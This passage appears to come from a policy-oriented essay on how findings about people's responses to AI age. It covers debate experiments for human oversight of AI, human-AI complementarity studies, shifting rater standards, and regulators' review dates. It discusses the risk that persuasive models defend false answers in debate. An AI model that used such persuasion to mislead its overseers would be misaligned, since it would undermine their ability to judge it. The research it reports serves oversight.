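The right v depends mostly on why the effect occurs. People doing several tasks at once miss an automated system's errors partly because their attention is limited, and this will probably remain true however familiar they are with AI. An effect that depends on surprise, such as the shock of seeing an algorithm make a mistake, could largely disappear once most people have had that experience.

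Results that are similar in people with very different amounts of experience should also be discounted only slightly, because the average will barely change as more people gain experience. This holds only if the comparison captures the effect of experience, and a small study that finds "no difference" between the groups may have missed one. The comparison also can't show how changes in the systems would affect the result.

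Old comparisons between people and a particular AI system deserve little weight, because a new model can reverse them within months. So do old findings that give someone a reason to adapt, such as a list of signs that reveal AI writing. These findings can still be worth collecting. Jang and colleagues point out that researchers may need to capture a fast-changing effect before it disappears in order to learn from it later.

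### Human judges in alignment research

AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people want, depends on findings of this kind. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that developers use human judgements at every stage of alignment training, from selecting data to supervising finished systems, but that researchers have hardly examined the properties of these judgements.

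*Debate* is a proposed way for people to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 507 people recruited through Prolific in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific subject, such as supersonic aircraft or quantum computers. In the main debate group, 92 people then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the two statements whether or not it was true.

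| | Right at first | Right afterwards | Wrong people who switched | Right people who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

In the debate group, people who started out wrong switched answers about three times as often as people who started out right. Random switching would have affected both equally, though it might still explain some of the improvement because the group started below 50%. The adviser mainly raised people's confidence, from an average of 57 to 73 out of 100. The direct comparison between the methods is less certain. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate than with the adviser, but the groups were so small that the 95% interval runs from about -6 to 24.

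The debate group improved by 16.3 points, with a standard error of about 4.9. If the benefit of debate typically drifts by 5 points a year, the result will lose half its weight in about a year. For now, the small sample is a bigger problem than drift, and a larger experiment would be well worth running.

The result found by Carro and colleagues may change over time, because more persuasive models may become better at defending false statements, and people who often hear confident arguments from chatbots may judge them differently. Carro and colleagues selected participants by first language and Prolific approval rating, not by experience of AI, so the result describes whatever mix of users the platform had at the time. An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), reported that human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate. That study covered different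 topics, including COVID-19, so the lower figure in 2026 is not evidence of a decline.

Using a fixed AI model as the judge would avoid the problem of people changing, but the model might not judge well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can improve on an AI's answers. More than 420 people answered questions on subjects ranging from science to spotting deception. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people were right 28.4% of the time alone and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. The model alone scored 37.7%. This help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but produced no statistically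 significant gain on those it got wrong.

Xu and colleagues measured both parts of this result in the same experiment, but the parts will probably age at different speeds. The near-tie between assisted people and the model applies to GPT-5-mini and should be discounted heavily. The finding that people mostly adopt good suggestions and seldom catch bad ones should be discounted much less, because it resembles what pilots, radiologists and students have done in experiments since the 1990s.

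Ratings used to train models also go out of date. If raters marked an answer "acceptable" in 2023, similar raters might have rejected it in 2024, so a company that pools both years' ratings may be training its model on two standards. Chen and colleagues recommend recording the date of each rating and having people judge the same set of answers in every period. They also suggest asking separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. A company that wants to satisfy current users may still prefer the newer standard, but it should know which one it is using.

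### Acting now or waiting for a new study

A regulator with an old finding can act on it or wait for a better one, and both can be costly. Suppose a rule costs C a year if the finding no longer holds, and having no rule causes harm worth H a year if it still does. If p is the probability that the finding still holds, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C a year and waiting has one of p·H. Acting is better when

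p > C ÷ (C + H).

Suppose a warning would produce a net benefit of £9 million a year if an old finding still holds and a net loss of £1 million a year if it doesn't. The regulator should issue the warning if there is more than a 10% chance that the finding still holds. If a ban on a useful medical tool would instead produce a net benefit of £1 million or a net loss of £9 million, that chance would have to exceed 90%. The regulator therefore shouldn't demand fresh evidence before every decision or assume that old evidence is always good enough.

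The regulator can also act and order a new study at the same time. If p is 60%, introducing the cheap warning now has an expected cost of £0.4 million a year, compared with £5.4 million for waiting. If a decisive one-year study then showed that the warning no longer worked, withdrawing it would save £4 million over the following four years. There is a 40% chance of that result, so the expected saving is £1.6 million, well above the study's cost of several hundred thousand pounds. This assumes that the regulator can withdraw the rule easily. If companies have to rebuild their products to comply, they will have spent much of the money before the new result arrives, which makes waiting more attractive.

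### Review dates in rules

A review date commits a regulator to checking whether a rule's evidence still holds, and the discount can help set that date. Orchinik and Rand found that warnings reduced AI's political persuasion by 48%, with a standard error of about 5.6 points. Suppose a regulator requires such warnings and considers them worthwhile if the reduction is at least 20%. If the effect typically drifts by 10 points a year with no trend, the chance that it still exceeds 20% stays above 90% for about four and a half years.

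But people may learn to ignore warnings they see every day. If the regulator expects the effect to shrink by 8 points a year on top of the drift, the chance falls below 90% after about 17 months. The review date depends far more on the assumed trend than on the precision of the original study. An early, inexpensive check on people who have already seen many warnings would show which schedule is more accurate.

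A rule based on one of these findings should name the finding, the date of the fieldwork and the result that would lead to a change in the rule. It should also say who pays for the new study, which has to start well before the review date. The time until review should be counted from the fieldwork, not from the day the rule takes effect. The trial with physicians in Pakistan ended in August 2025, so it will be more than two years old when Article 14 of the EU's AI Act starts to apply to many high-risk systems in December 2027. Applying Article 50, which exempts chatbots that are obviously AI, requires up-to-date evidence about what people find obvious.

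A rule also needs a default in case the new study is late or inconclusive. Under a *sunset clause*, the rule expires unless the regulator renews it, which gives companies that dislike the rule a reason to delay the research. Under an ordinary review clause, the rule continues until someone changes it, so an obsolete rule can stay in force for years because nobody has time to reopen it. Comparing C and H can also settle which default to use. A cheap warning that may prevent serious harm should continue by default, while an expensive ban with small benefits should expire unless new evidence supports it.
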